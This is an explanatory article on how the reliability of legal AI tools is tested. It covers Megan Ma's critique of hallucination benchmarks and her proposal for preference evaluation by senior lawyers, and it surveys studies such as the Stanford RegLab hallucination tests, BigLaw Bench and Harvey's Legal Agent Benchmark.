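# Megan Ma on testing the reliability of legal language models

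## What does it mean for a legal language model to be reliable, and why do experts disagree?

Lawyers use language models to research the law, summarize documents and draft contracts and court papers. A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and writes by predicting the next piece of text, one piece at a time. Researchers try to measure whether lawyers can rely on the results, but they do not all measure the same thing. Megan Ma, a legal scholar at Stanford Law School, is one of several who think the usual scores leave out much of what lawyers care about and want experienced lawyers to judge these systems on real legal work.

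Ma earned her doctorate in law at Sciences Po and taught there, according to her official Stanford Law School biography, *Megan Ma*. On 15 September 2025 the school launched the Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab, or liftlab, with Ma as executive director and the law professor Julian Nyarko as faculty director. The lab's purpose is to explore how AI can make legal services better and more widely accessible, as well as faster and cheaper, according to the school's announcement, *Stanford Law Unveils liftlab, a Groundbreaking AI Initiative* (2025). In the announcement, Ma described the lab as a "neutral space" for testing tools that law firms have no time to test themselves. The lab's founding advisors include several law firms and the legal technology company Harvey.

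Many legal AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system first fetches documents, such as court decisions, from a database and the model then writes its answer from them. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. Scoring is simple when each task has a short answer that a computer can check against a key. A memo or a contract draft has no such key, so a lawyer or another language model has to read it. Researchers call a model that does this job an autograder. In rubric scoring, the reader grades one output against a list of criteria fixed in advance, with points for each, such as whether a memo mentions the filing deadline or names the right statute. In comparative judgment, also known as preference evaluation, the reader picks the better of two outputs.

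### Four things a test might measure

A test of reliability might check whether a model's statements of law are true. It might check source fidelity, meaning whether the model cites real authorities and describes their contents accurately. It might check whether the model gives similar answers when someone repeats a question, or whether the finished work is good.

Suppose a bakery wants to get out of a five-year flour contract, and a model drafts the advice. The memo cites six real court decisions and describes them accurately, and its account of contract law is correct. Ten runs of the same request produce nearly the same memo. The memo advises the bakery to sue the supplier over late deliveries, but it never mentions that the contract, which the model was given, lets either side leave on sixty days' notice. The memo would pass a check of its citations, its account of the law and its consistency,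 but a supervising partner would still send it back because the work is poor.

A memo can also fail on source fidelity but come much closer to what the client needs, as when it correctly tells the bakery to give notice but cites one invented case in support. A lawyer who filed that memo in court would still be in trouble. The word "hallucination" covers invented cases, real cases that do not support the claim, and misstatements of law or fact. Other researchers at Stanford have measured how often legal tools hallucinate, but a tool with a low rate could still give the bakery bad advice.

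People easily mistake consistency for correctness. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used a model to condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, then asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win. They asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with the model's settings at their least random. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

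Those models and their percentages are long out of date, but the study still shows that steadiness and correctness are different. Claude 3.5 was by far the steadiest of the three, yet its answers matched the real court's decision only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. A high figure would be surprising, since the judges themselves had split. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model found none of the analyses unsound. The answers differed because the model weighted the competing arguments differently from run to run.

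A model can also be consistently wrong. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), models answered 30 questions about ten contracts, twelve times each. One small model, Qwen-3.5-4B, got 17 questions right every time but kept repeating a wrong answer on two others. Changing the wording of a question is a harder test than repeating it. In *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of how models judge the ordinary meaning of legal language, every model's answers shifted with the form of the question. Some models, like "stopped clocks", gave nearly the same answer whatever the scenario, so they would do very well on a test that only repeats questions.

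The quality of finished work is the hardest of the four to define. Winning in court is a poor measure of it. In *JudgmentBench*, the dataset Ma and others later used to compare rubrics with preferences, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong brief can lose on bad facts, and a weak one can win because the law plainly favors its side. Contracts are no easier to judge. Nyarko, who teaches contracts, said in the Stanford Law School interview *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that students at the end of a thirteen-week course probably could not say what a good contract is, partly because academics do not agree either.

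### The 2023 study of expert annotation

Ma and Nyarko had run into this problem before liftlab existed. To build a benchmark, researchers usually ask people to label or score documents, then settle on one label per item as the correct answer, or "gold standard". Ma, Waldon and Nyarko (2023) argue that this method needs rethinking where the labels require nuanced expertise. Their paper for the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, *Conceptual Questions in Developing Expert-Annotated Data*, reports a small pilot study in which experts evaluated the "document-level coherence" of bespoke contracts, which are written for one particular deal. Even the most highly trained experts differed significantly in their evaluations.

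Judging whether a whole contract is coherent is different from finding a clause in it. If a lawyer points to the sentence that sets the notice period, a colleague can check it. To judge the coherence of a forty-page contract, a lawyer has to consider how its parts relate, such as whether the cap on liability makes sense given the insurance clause, or whether a definition on page two still fits the way the drafters use the term on page thirty.

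Another of Ma's projects from the same year suggests one way good lawyers could disagree about this. *Elasticity Rebooted* (Ma and Galka, 2023) examined intentional vagueness in contracts, which it called elasticity, and described it as room for the parties to manage the unknown. One reader may see a promise to use "reasonable efforts" as an issue left unsettled, while another may see it as a sensible choice by two companies that trust each other. This is only a guess about what divided the experts in the pilot.

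The pilot's lessons are, in the paper's word, "preliminary", and the pilot is too small to show how common such disagreement is. It does show that training alone does not make the disagreement go away. If that holds more widely, a benchmark with a single answer key is flawed, because where two qualified lawyers would give different answers for good reasons, the key records only one of them, and a model that gives the other loses the point.

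Larger studies of law exams have measured how much graders disagree. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was .58, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a German mock exam, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 scripts using the model solution. The gap between a script's best and worst grade averaged 6.47 points on a scale of 18. Having that many graders widens the gap somewhat, but a third of the scale is still large.

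### Real disagreement, or a bad question?

Perhaps the answers varied only because the graders were careless or the question was vague, in which case the spread is evidence about the study and not about the law. Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023) write that people who build legal datasets usually assume annotators should agree if the guidelines are clear. The researchers doubt that this holds in law, but anyone who accepts it will respond to a spread of answers by fixing the instructions and trying again.

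The exam evidence supports this view. In another German mock exam that Nagl reviews, grades spread over 5.25 points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 points in a group with one, so a good part of the spread probably came from graders who did not know what to reward. Grades also rise with length and legible handwriting, neither of which reflects a view about the law. In the 1968 study, a single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, but the average of all 17 reached .96, which is what one would expect if the professors shared a rough sense of quality and each added some error of their own. But the .96 does not show that all the disagreement was error, because averaging removes a dissenting grader's considered opinion as well as a tired grader's slip.

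"Coherence" is open to the same suspicion. Contract lawyers share no settled legal definition of it, and some of the experts in Ma's pilot may have been answering different questions. The experts may also have disagreed because they lacked facts, which is neither error nor principled disagreement. Nyarko said in the same interview that few people have hard data on which contract terms carry the most risk, so drafters fall back on experience. Lawyers with different experience will then disagree, and better data might bring them closer to agreement.

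A French study shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two legal experts read 1,015 passages from court decisions, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and decide whether the court had applied the article without naming it. The two agreed on 66.6% of the pairs. The researchers treat the disagreement as a sign of real uncertainty, and the evidence partly supports them. In 43.4% of the disputed cases, the expert who broke the ties found that the passage only stated facts or a party's claims, and the line between fact and law is notoriously blurry. Random mistakes would not cluster in this way. But one of the two experts answered yes to 67% of the pairs and the other to 50%, so some of the disagreement arose because one was stricter. The pairs were also unusually hard, because the researchers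 had kept only those that an AI model had already accepted.

One sensible way to separate the explanations is to clarify the question before measuring disagreement. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 pilot samples, and the researchers revised the guidelines wherever they proved unclear. Five people then labeled each item. All five gave different labels in about 1% of cases, which the researchers took as a sign that the guidelines were no longer the problem. That check is weak, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time. Revising the guidelines first is still right, and a researcher could add two easy steps: asking the same expert again some weeks later, which exposes carelessness, and asking for reasons, which shows when people read the question differently.

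The most useful evidence comes from the Thai bar exam, though from only 15 answers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners graded essays under the official grading regulation. By Nagl's account, their agreement was .36 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and .75 where the regulation was explicit. Vagueness in the rule they had to apply explains that difference much better than carelessness, since the same three people did all the grading. Practicing lawyers face a similar problem all the time, because clients tend to pay for advice on exactly the points where a statute or contract is unclear. In such cases, rewriting the test question until everyone agrees could remove the part that needed a lawyer.

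Law schools and courts have long had to deal with this, and German examination law has a rule for it. An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. A defensible but thinly argued answer can still earn fewer points than a strong one. A benchmark could likewise accept more than one conclusion and give credit for the argument.

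Publishing annotators' disagreements would also help. *I beg to differ* (2023), a study of how legal datasets handle disagreement, found that publications often give little information about how the original annotations were turned into the gold standard, which makes the result hard to judge. For *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), an arbiter settled every dispute, and the researchers released all the original labels alongside the settled ones so that anyone can see where the annotators disagreed.

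Using a model to grade does not avoid the problem. In the Thai study, where the regulation was silent, 22 of 26 autograders gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading. None reproduced the third examiner's reading, which was also defensible.

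## What did the Stanford hallucination studies find, and what does Ma say they miss?

Two Stanford studies measured how often AI systems get the law wrong. Ma wrote neither of them. Both come from the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), which the law professor Daniel Ho directs, and its partners. Ma complains that a law firm cannot judge from tests of this kind whether a tool is useful.

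In the earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four general-purpose models about real US federal court cases, drawn at random from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts. They used fourteen kinds of question, from the easiest, such as whether a case existed or which judge wrote the opinion, to the hardest, such as its central holding, the legal principle the case stands for. The models had no database to consult. In the published version, hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did worst on the district courts, where most lawsuits begin. All four models are now obsolete, so these figures are only of historical interest.

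### Testing the tools that lawyers buy

By the time that study appeared, the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling research tools built on RAG and advertising it as a solution to hallucination. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 202 questions, which they registered publicly in March 2024, before testing began, so that nobody could suspect them of picking questions the tools got wrong.

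Eighty of the questions were general legal research, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 were about the law in a particular place or time, such as a point on which appeals courts disagree, and 30 asked for simple facts about cases. The last 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

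The researchers pasted each question into Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database. They scored every response by hand. A fourth scorer, who had not seen the first three scorers' labels, regraded 48 responses and agreed with 85.4% of them. Lawyers can mostly agree on whether a case supports a claim, though they could not do so on the coherence of a contract in Ma's 2023 pilot.

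A response counted as correct if it was factually right and relevant, and as incorrect if it contained any false information. The scorers then checked the sources for the correct responses. A response was "grounded" if its key claims cited relevant legal documents that supported them, "misgrounded" if the source did not support the claim or did not apply, and "ungrounded" if the key claims had no citation. Incorrect and misgrounded responses counted as hallucinations, while refusals and ungrounded responses counted as incomplete. Only a response that was both correct and grounded counted as accurate.

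| Tool (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools, so they were an improvement. The comparison is slightly biased against GPT-4, because the researchers had instructed it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to give answers it would otherwise have qualified. The legal tools also hallucinated less partly because they sometimes didn't answer. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, and it often gave no answer. Nearly half of its complete responses were hallucinations. Westlaw's tool was at a disadvantage because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a single false statement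 was enough to fail a whole answer.

Many of the errors involved real cases. *Doo v. Packwood*, a California appeal from 1968, concerned a building that had changed hands with a restrictive covenant, a binding promise not to run a grocery store there. Westlaw's tool cited it as a case in which the court found such a covenant potentially inequitable and unenforceable. The citation is accurate and the subject is right, but the trial court had found the covenant unenforceable and the appeal court reversed that finding. The tool had apparently presented the overturned ruling as the outcome of the appeal.

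If a shopkeeper wanted to open a grocery in a building with the same kind of covenant, and the shopkeeper's lawyer cited *Doo*, the lawyer would be giving the other side a precedent. Checking that the case exists would not catch the mistake. Someone would have to read what the court decided, so Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. They also point out that the LexisNexis promise meant little if it covered only whether the links led to real documents. A tool could have kept that promise by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

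### How the choice of questions moves the score

The first version of the study, from May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. A Thomson Reuters spokesman objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product, and they replied that the company had refused them access to the right one, Steven Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse, a news service that LexisNexis owns. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and AI-Assisted Research did worse than the product they had first tested, with the 33% hallucination rate shown in the table.

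The company responded by publishing its own error rate, 10%, for the first time. Guha, Zhang and colleagues discuss the gap between the two numbers in *There is no free benchmark* (2026). They are not neutral, since Ho and another co-author also worked on the Magesh study. (Nyarko, Ma's colleague at liftlab, is a co-author too.) They suggest that the company and the academics may have asked different questions, but nobody outside the company can tell, because only the academics released theirs.

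Both figures could be right. A tool that gets 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong would have an error rate of 10% on a test where one question in seven is hard, and 33% on a test where four in five are hard. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they say that their rate does not estimate how often lawyers' everyday queries go wrong. They were testing the sellers' claim that RAG had solved hallucination, and a hard test is fair for that purpose. A firm deciding whether to buy the tool needs the everyday rate, which it cannot get from this study.

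An easy test can also mislead, by making a tool look better than it is. Paxton AI, another legal AI company, announced in a press release that it had scored more than 94% accuracy on the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha and colleagues, the test only covered whether one case had explicitly overruled another. Very simple programs that count words and ignore their order get nearly everything right on that dataset, so a score of 94% is not impressive.

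Because a model's answers can change from run to run, a benchmark's designer also has to decide how many times to ask each question and whether to count the best, worst or average answer. Suppose two tools each give a wrong answer 20% of the time. Tool A always fails on the same fifth of the questions, while Tool B has a 20% chance of getting any question wrong. If the tester asks each question once, the tools get about the same score. If the tester asks each question five times and counts any wrong answer as a failure on that question, Tool A still fails 20% of the questions and Tool B fails 67%. If the tester counts only the best answer, Tool B looks almost perfect. A lawyer might catch Tool B's mistakes by asking again, but would never catch Tool A's that way.

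The way a model is prompted can also change its ranking. Guha and colleagues note that Google used a nonstandard way of prompting its Gemini model on a general-knowledge benchmark and reported that Gemini had beaten GPT-4. When both models were tested under the same conditions, GPT-4 scored higher.

Dahl and colleagues had no answer key for five of their harder question types, so they asked each question twice and counted a hallucination when the two answers contradicted each other, since at least one had to be false. This method misses any error that a model repeats. ChatGPT 4's measured hallucination rate was only 8% on questions about what happened to a dispute after the Supreme Court ruled, but the true rate was probably much higher. The model tended to answer that the case had ended there, although the Supreme Court often sends cases back to lower courts for more proceedings.

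Ma has treated this variation mainly as a problem for researchers. In *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, Ranjan and Ma (2024) note that others may be unable to reproduce the exact documents a model writes in an experiment, and they plan to publish their prompts to help. Publishing prompts is good practice, but it does little for a lawyer who gets sound advice from a tool one day and different advice the next. A buyer would also want to know how much a tool's answers vary.

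### Ma's objection, and a reply

Ranjan and Ma's main criticism is that most published hallucination tests have models recall "hyper-specific court opinions or niche statutes", which is not how lawyers work. The resulting rates therefore do not show whether a model helps anyone write a memo or a contract.

This describes the Dahl study well. Few lawyers need a model to identify who wrote a randomly chosen district court opinion, because they can look it up. Ranjan and Ma also cite the Magesh study for this point, but the point is much weaker there. Only 30 of that study's 202 questions asked for bare facts about cases. One of the others asked whether, in the Sixth Circuit, federal disability law requires employers to accommodate a disability that makes it hard to commute. A client could ask an employment lawyer in Ohio that question in any week. Hallucination rates were also high on the general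 research questions, so the result did not depend on the obscure ones.

The part about usefulness is more convincing. Magesh and colleagues accept that a tool with many hidden errors may still be valuable for some purposes, such as starting a line of research. A lawyer who wants ten cases to read, for example, can tolerate two bad ones. The study also did not test drafting a memo, which is very different from answering a research question.

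US appeals courts now impose fees, fines and bar referrals on lawyers who file unverified citations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count shows that the harm is common and that courts take it seriously, but it is not an error rate, and it would grow with the use of AI even if the tools stayed the same. The client can suffer too, as the shopkeeper would after signing a lease in reliance on *Doo*. Good writing in the rest of the document does not undo either kind of damage.

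Source fidelity is therefore a separate requirement that a draft must meet before its other merits count. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes checking whether each important claim has a supporting authority for the right jurisdiction and date.

Saving time is a large part of why firms buy these tools. That weakens one possible defense of Ma's view, which is that a false citation only takes up lawyers' time because they have to check every citation anyway. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) recounts that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without developing hard metrics, because reviewing the output took so much work that any gain in efficiency was difficult to measure. A tool's hallucination rate helps a firm predict how much checking it will have to do, so it helps answer Ma's own question about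 usefulness. Asking experienced lawyers which draft they like better would not replace it, because a lawyer who read the sentence about *Doo* in a polished memo would see nothing wrong without opening the case.

### Where error rates stand now

The tools in the Magesh study are more than two years old, and LexisNexis released a second generation of its product soon after the tests. Newer evidence is patchy, but some of it measures errors and quality in the same piece of work, which neither RegLab study did.

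Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomized trial in which upper-level law students did six legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's general reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses RAG. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and both made students more productive on five of the six tasks. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), the trial had 127 students, and hallucinations appeared about as often in work done with Vincent AI as in work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced hallucinations.

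The o1-preview result supports both sides of the argument, because the model deepened the students' legal analysis but also put false material into their work. A hallucination test alone would not have measured the better analysis, though a reader who judged only the analysis could have missed the false material. The trial tested 2024 tools with students rather than practicing lawyers, so its exact figures will not apply to a law firm today.

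In July 2025, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, tested several legal tools and ChatGPT on 200 legal research questions of the kinds that come up in private practice. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that every system scored higher than the lawyers used as a baseline. Half of the score depended on accuracy, which required an answer with no incorrect elements, and another part depended on whether the citations were relevant and valid. According to Legal Cheek, the lawyers did better on the more complex questions, by an average of nine percentage points. The systems got each question once, with no follow-up, which is not how a careful lawyer would use them. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the test cannot show whether their products have improved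 since 2024.

Court records contain limited evidence about those products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. In October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. These cases show that people still file errors after using the leading tools, but not how often, because nobody counts the briefs without mistakes.

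The evidence on whether general chatbots have improved is mixed. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes models as vastly better than those in the Dahl study. But *Commit or Abstain?* cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced, did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Price may be part of the explanation. Researchers conclude in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that hallucination rates in legal work are probably not improving among free and low-cost models. They also found that models are getting better at checking citations but still make mistakes. People who go to court without a lawyer are likely to depend on the cheaper models and are the least able to tell when a model's account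 of a case is wrong.

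## What does Ma propose to test instead?

Ma criticizes hallucination tests in a short paper she wrote with Riya Ranjan, of Stanford's computer science department, for a 2024 workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Most of the paper is about other faults in legal benchmarks and a way to fix them. Ranjan and Ma think that benchmarks divide legal work into tasks too small to resemble a lawyer's job, and that lawyers judge each other's work by more than accuracy and completeness. They want senior lawyers to compare finished documents and explain their preferences.

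### Small tasks with fixed answers

*LegalBench* (2023), which Nyarko co-wrote, is a set of 162 tasks sorted by the kind of legal reasoning they require. Some tasks, for instance, use yes-or-no questions to test whether a model can tell if a contract clause caps a party's liability.

Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, who built LegalBench, acknowledge the drawbacks of this format in *Building GenAI Benchmarks* (2024). They give the example of a worker who asks whether an employer can fire someone for telling a coworker their salary. A good answer states the legal rule and applies it to the facts, and the most rigorous way to grade it is to have a lawyer read it. Lawyers can charge more than $1,000 an hour, which helps explain why most legal benchmarks use multiple choice or classification instead. They accept that these formats leave out essential parts of legal reasoning and can change how competent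 a model appears.

Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, from several British universities, came to a similar view in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (2025). They examined 140 papers on language models in law and found that researchers often overlooked the professional settings in which people would use the tools. Studies of document analysis typically had models sort text into categories or pull out facts, and rarely combined such tasks into anything like a full contract review. Ranjan and Ma add that few benchmarks compare a model with a human lawyer doing the same job from start to finish.

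### BigLaw Bench and its points

Harvey had already tried to make testing closer to legal practice. According to its *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its lawyers built the tasks from time entries, the short descriptions of work that lawyers write when billing clients. One task is to draft board resolutions for hiring a lawyer who is related to an officer of the company. The full set has 100 tasks, most of them private.

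Each task has its own rubric. An output earns points for every required element and loses points for faults such as hallucinations, irrelevant material or the wrong tone. The answer score is the total divided by the positive points available, so an output that earns 15 points out of 20 and loses 2 for an invented fact scores 65%. A separate source score measures how many of the correct statements have an accurate source. Harvey reported an answer score of 74% for its own models, higher than the scores of the general-purpose ones.

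Ranjan and Ma call the points arbitrary. They object that style and structure count for much less than individual facts, and that outsiders cannot see who scored the outputs or who decided that a passage was "extraneous". The weights matter because they can decide which output wins. Suppose a rubric gives three points for each of five facts and one point for clear organization. A muddled memo with all five facts scores 15 out of 16, or 94%, while a clear memo that misses one fact scores 81%. If clear organization is worth five points, the clear memo wins by 85% to 75%.

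Harvey says it based each score on the element's importance to the task, but its announcement does not explain how it judged importance. Yang and colleagues, who include Ma, have since reported that legal experts wrote the rubrics and other legal experts reviewed them.

Ranjan and Ma also say that the points fail to capture creativity and thoroughness. The criticism is a little unfair about thoroughness, since a list of required elements largely tests for that. It is fairer about creativity, because a good argument earns no credit if the rubric's writer didn't think of it.

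### Differences between lawyers

Ranjan and Ma also object to holding every answer to one standard. They cite Ma's 2023 study as showing that even senior attorneys "rarely converge" in their conclusions, but that study was a small pilot on the coherence of contracts and can't establish such a general claim.

Their argument would still hold with a weaker claim. Two partners at the same firm might read a lawsuit equally well, but one would fight it and the other would settle early. Ranjan and Ma think that such differences produce better strategy, and that a benchmark should measure whether a model provokes lawyers to think differently. An accuracy score does not measure this, and a preference rating might not either, because partners may prefer the draft that matches what they already thought.

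### The proposed test, in one employment case

Ranjan and Ma, in *Motivations for Reframing Legal Large Language Model Benchmarking*, the poster for their paper, show how the test would work. They start with a whole workflow. A worker has sued an employer for discrimination and wrongful termination, and the employer's lawyers have the complaint, the document that opens the lawsuit. From it they need four documents:

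1. A research memo on possible defense strategies, for use inside the firm.
2. A motion to dismiss under Rule 12(b)(6) of the federal court rules, which lets a judge throw out a claim that would fail even if all the alleged facts were true.
3. A draft of the response that the worker's lawyers might file, so that the defense can prepare its rebuttal.
4. A first draft of a settlement agreement.

An error in the memo can spoil the later documents. Before suing for discrimination, US workers generally have to take the claim to a government agency by a deadline. If the memo overlooks that this worker missed the deadline, the motion may lack its best argument and the employer may offer too much to settle. Ranjan and Ma do not specify whether a model would build on its own earlier drafts or start afresh each time. Building on its own drafts would be harder and much closer to real work.

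The researchers then collect versions of each document from general-purpose models, commercial legal tools and associates, the junior lawyers who would normally write it. The associates' versions are a useful baseline because a firm thinking of buying a tool wants to know how the tool compares with its own associates.

Senior partners compare the machine's work with the associate's without knowing which is which. They rate their preference on a seven-point scale, which can show which draft they prefer and how strongly, and they write a detailed justification.

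Finally, the researchers turn the justifications into criteria. The poster's sample evaluation of the settlement agreement yields four: broad protections, simple payment terms, no additional obligations and minimal risk. These are an employer's criteria. The worker's lawyer might want additional obligations, such as a promise to give a good reference, so a list like this is useful only if it is labeled with the side the lawyer represents.

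This last step brings the method back toward a rubric. BigLaw Bench's experts decided in advance what a good answer needs, whereas Ranjan and Ma would take their criteria from partners' reactions to actual drafts. They might discover qualities that nobody would have thought to list. But merging ten partners' reasons into one set of criteria would erase the differences that Ranjan and Ma want to preserve, unless they reported which partners valued what.

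Ma and Ranjan (2025) then published a pilot experiment, *Human-Machine Legal Preference Benchmarking*, in the proceedings of the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law. According to the paper's full title, the experiment compared language models, enterprise tools and humans on legal tasks.

### The precedent from medicine

Ranjan and Ma cite a medical benchmark, *MedAlign* (Fleming, Lozano and colleagues, 2023), as a precedent. Fifteen clinicians supplied 983 distinct requests they would want an AI assistant to carry out using patients' records, such as summarizing a patient's asthma care plan. Nine clinicians then assessed how six systems, three of them versions of GPT-4, had handled 303 of the requests. They marked each response correct or incorrect and ranked the six responses to each request by quality, without knowing which system had written each one.

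The two measures mostly agreed, but they ranked the top two differently. The version of GPT-4 with the most correct responses got 65.0% right, against 60.1% for the runner-up, yet the clinicians preferred the runner-up slightly more often. The difference in preference is so small that it may be due to chance.

Ranjan and Ma rely on a different result, from Fleming and colleagues, who tested whether automated metrics would rank the systems as clinicians did. Many of these metrics score a response by its similarity to a clinician's own answer. On a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated, the best metric scored .37. Ranjan and Ma take this as confirmation that preference needs to be measured directly, because the usual metrics track it only moderately.

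But the clinicians' agreement with each other was only .44, so the best formula matched a clinician nearly as well as another clinician did. Fleming and colleagues concluded that automated metrics could let researchers make progress without organizing clinicians to label responses, which is almost the opposite of the lesson Ranjan and Ma drew.

MedAlign more strongly supports the complaint about unrealistic tasks. Researchers often test medical models on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but only 17% of the clinicians' requests were of that kind. In another 68%, clinicians asked the assistant to find and summarize information in a patient's record.

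### Would the results hold up?

Partners at different firms may prefer different things. Ranjan and Ma concede that their results may vary too much to replicate exactly, but say the observations would still inform research. A firm choosing a tool for its own lawyers can rely on its partners' preferences, but a client, whom Ranjan and Ma also hope to help, can't use those preferences to judge whether the tool is good in general.

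Collecting more ratings is the obvious way to find out whether they repeat, but it is expensive. Suppose five partners each compare three tools' drafts with an associate's for each of the four documents in the employment case. At 20 minutes per comparison, that would take 20 hours and cost $20,000 at $1,000 an hour, for one lawsuit. The results would also go out of date quickly, because companies keep updating their models.

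The workflows are also American. A Rule 12(b)(6) motion, for example, is a US federal court filing. Ranjan and Ma accept that a limited set of tasks may not reflect practice elsewhere, particularly outside the West and in countries without common law. They propose adding workflows from other countries and having local lawyers judge them, and they cite work with generative AI tools in Singapore as a start. This is sensible, but it requires a new test for each legal system.

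*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) shows why an American result might not apply in India. Its models, which are now old, struggled with specialized legal research, and India has little digitized, publicly accessible legal data. A research tool that satisfies partners in New York could do badly in Delhi because it has too little material to search.

Lawyers might also prefer a draft because it is longer or more polished. The JudgmentBench team later tried to measure the effect of length. Ranjan and Ma would probably defend some preference for polish, since they complain that BigLaw Bench gives style too little weight, and a judge has to read the motion. Asking partners to justify their choice offers some protection because they have to look at the substance, though people are good at finding reasons for a choice they have already made.

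Companies can also exploit preferences. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users pick the better of two chatbots' answers, and companies cite its rankings in their marketing. Guha and colleagues recount that Meta entered a different version of its model from the one it released, and that a few favored companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best. A public ranking based on lawyers' preferences would tempt vendors to do the same.

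### Testing the lawyer and the tool together

The 2024 proposal compares a machine's draft with a person's, but in a law firm a person will often work on the machine's draft. Ma's lab, Stanford Law School's Legal Innovation through Frontier Technology Lab (liftlab), wants to test people and machines working together. The lab says a high benchmark score does not necessarily make a tool useful in practice, so it studies how AI helps or hinders people in complex, collaborative work such as due diligence, the review of a company's contracts and records before a deal. The randomized trial in which law students worked with Vincent AI or o1-preview was a test of this sort.

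Ma gave an example in an interview with the legal software company Josef, which summarizes it in *When should lawyers step in?*. One of her projects, a plugin for Microsoft Word, got a lukewarm reception. The developers moved it to a simple web page without changing the underlying system, and users then said it was what they needed. A blind comparison of drafts would have found no difference between the two versions, because the same system produced both.

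In the same interview, Ma describes hallucination as fundamental to how language models work and says a tool should signal when a human needs to take over. To test how well a tool does this, a researcher would have to plant errors in drafts and count how many lawyers caught with the tool's help, because partners' preferences between finished drafts don't measure it.

### How far Harvey's agent benchmark goes

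In May 2026 Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which meets part of Ma's complaint. It has 1,250 tasks for AI agents, which are models that can open files, run programs and carry out many steps on their own. In *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) concede that LegalBench and their own BigLaw Bench tested only short pieces of reasoning. They list liftlab among the contributors.

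One task concerns the fictional purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent gets a short instruction from a partner and a folder containing eight important contracts among other papers. It has to find the provisions that take effect when the company changes owners, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The agent completes the task only if its work meets all 57 criteria in the rubric.

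This is much closer to an associate's job than answering a yes-or-no question about a clause, and models' scores on short tasks are a poor guide to how well they do it. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.3% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* leaderboard. On Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a LAB leaderboard from November, Gemini 4 Argon came first with 27.1% of tasks completed, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0%.

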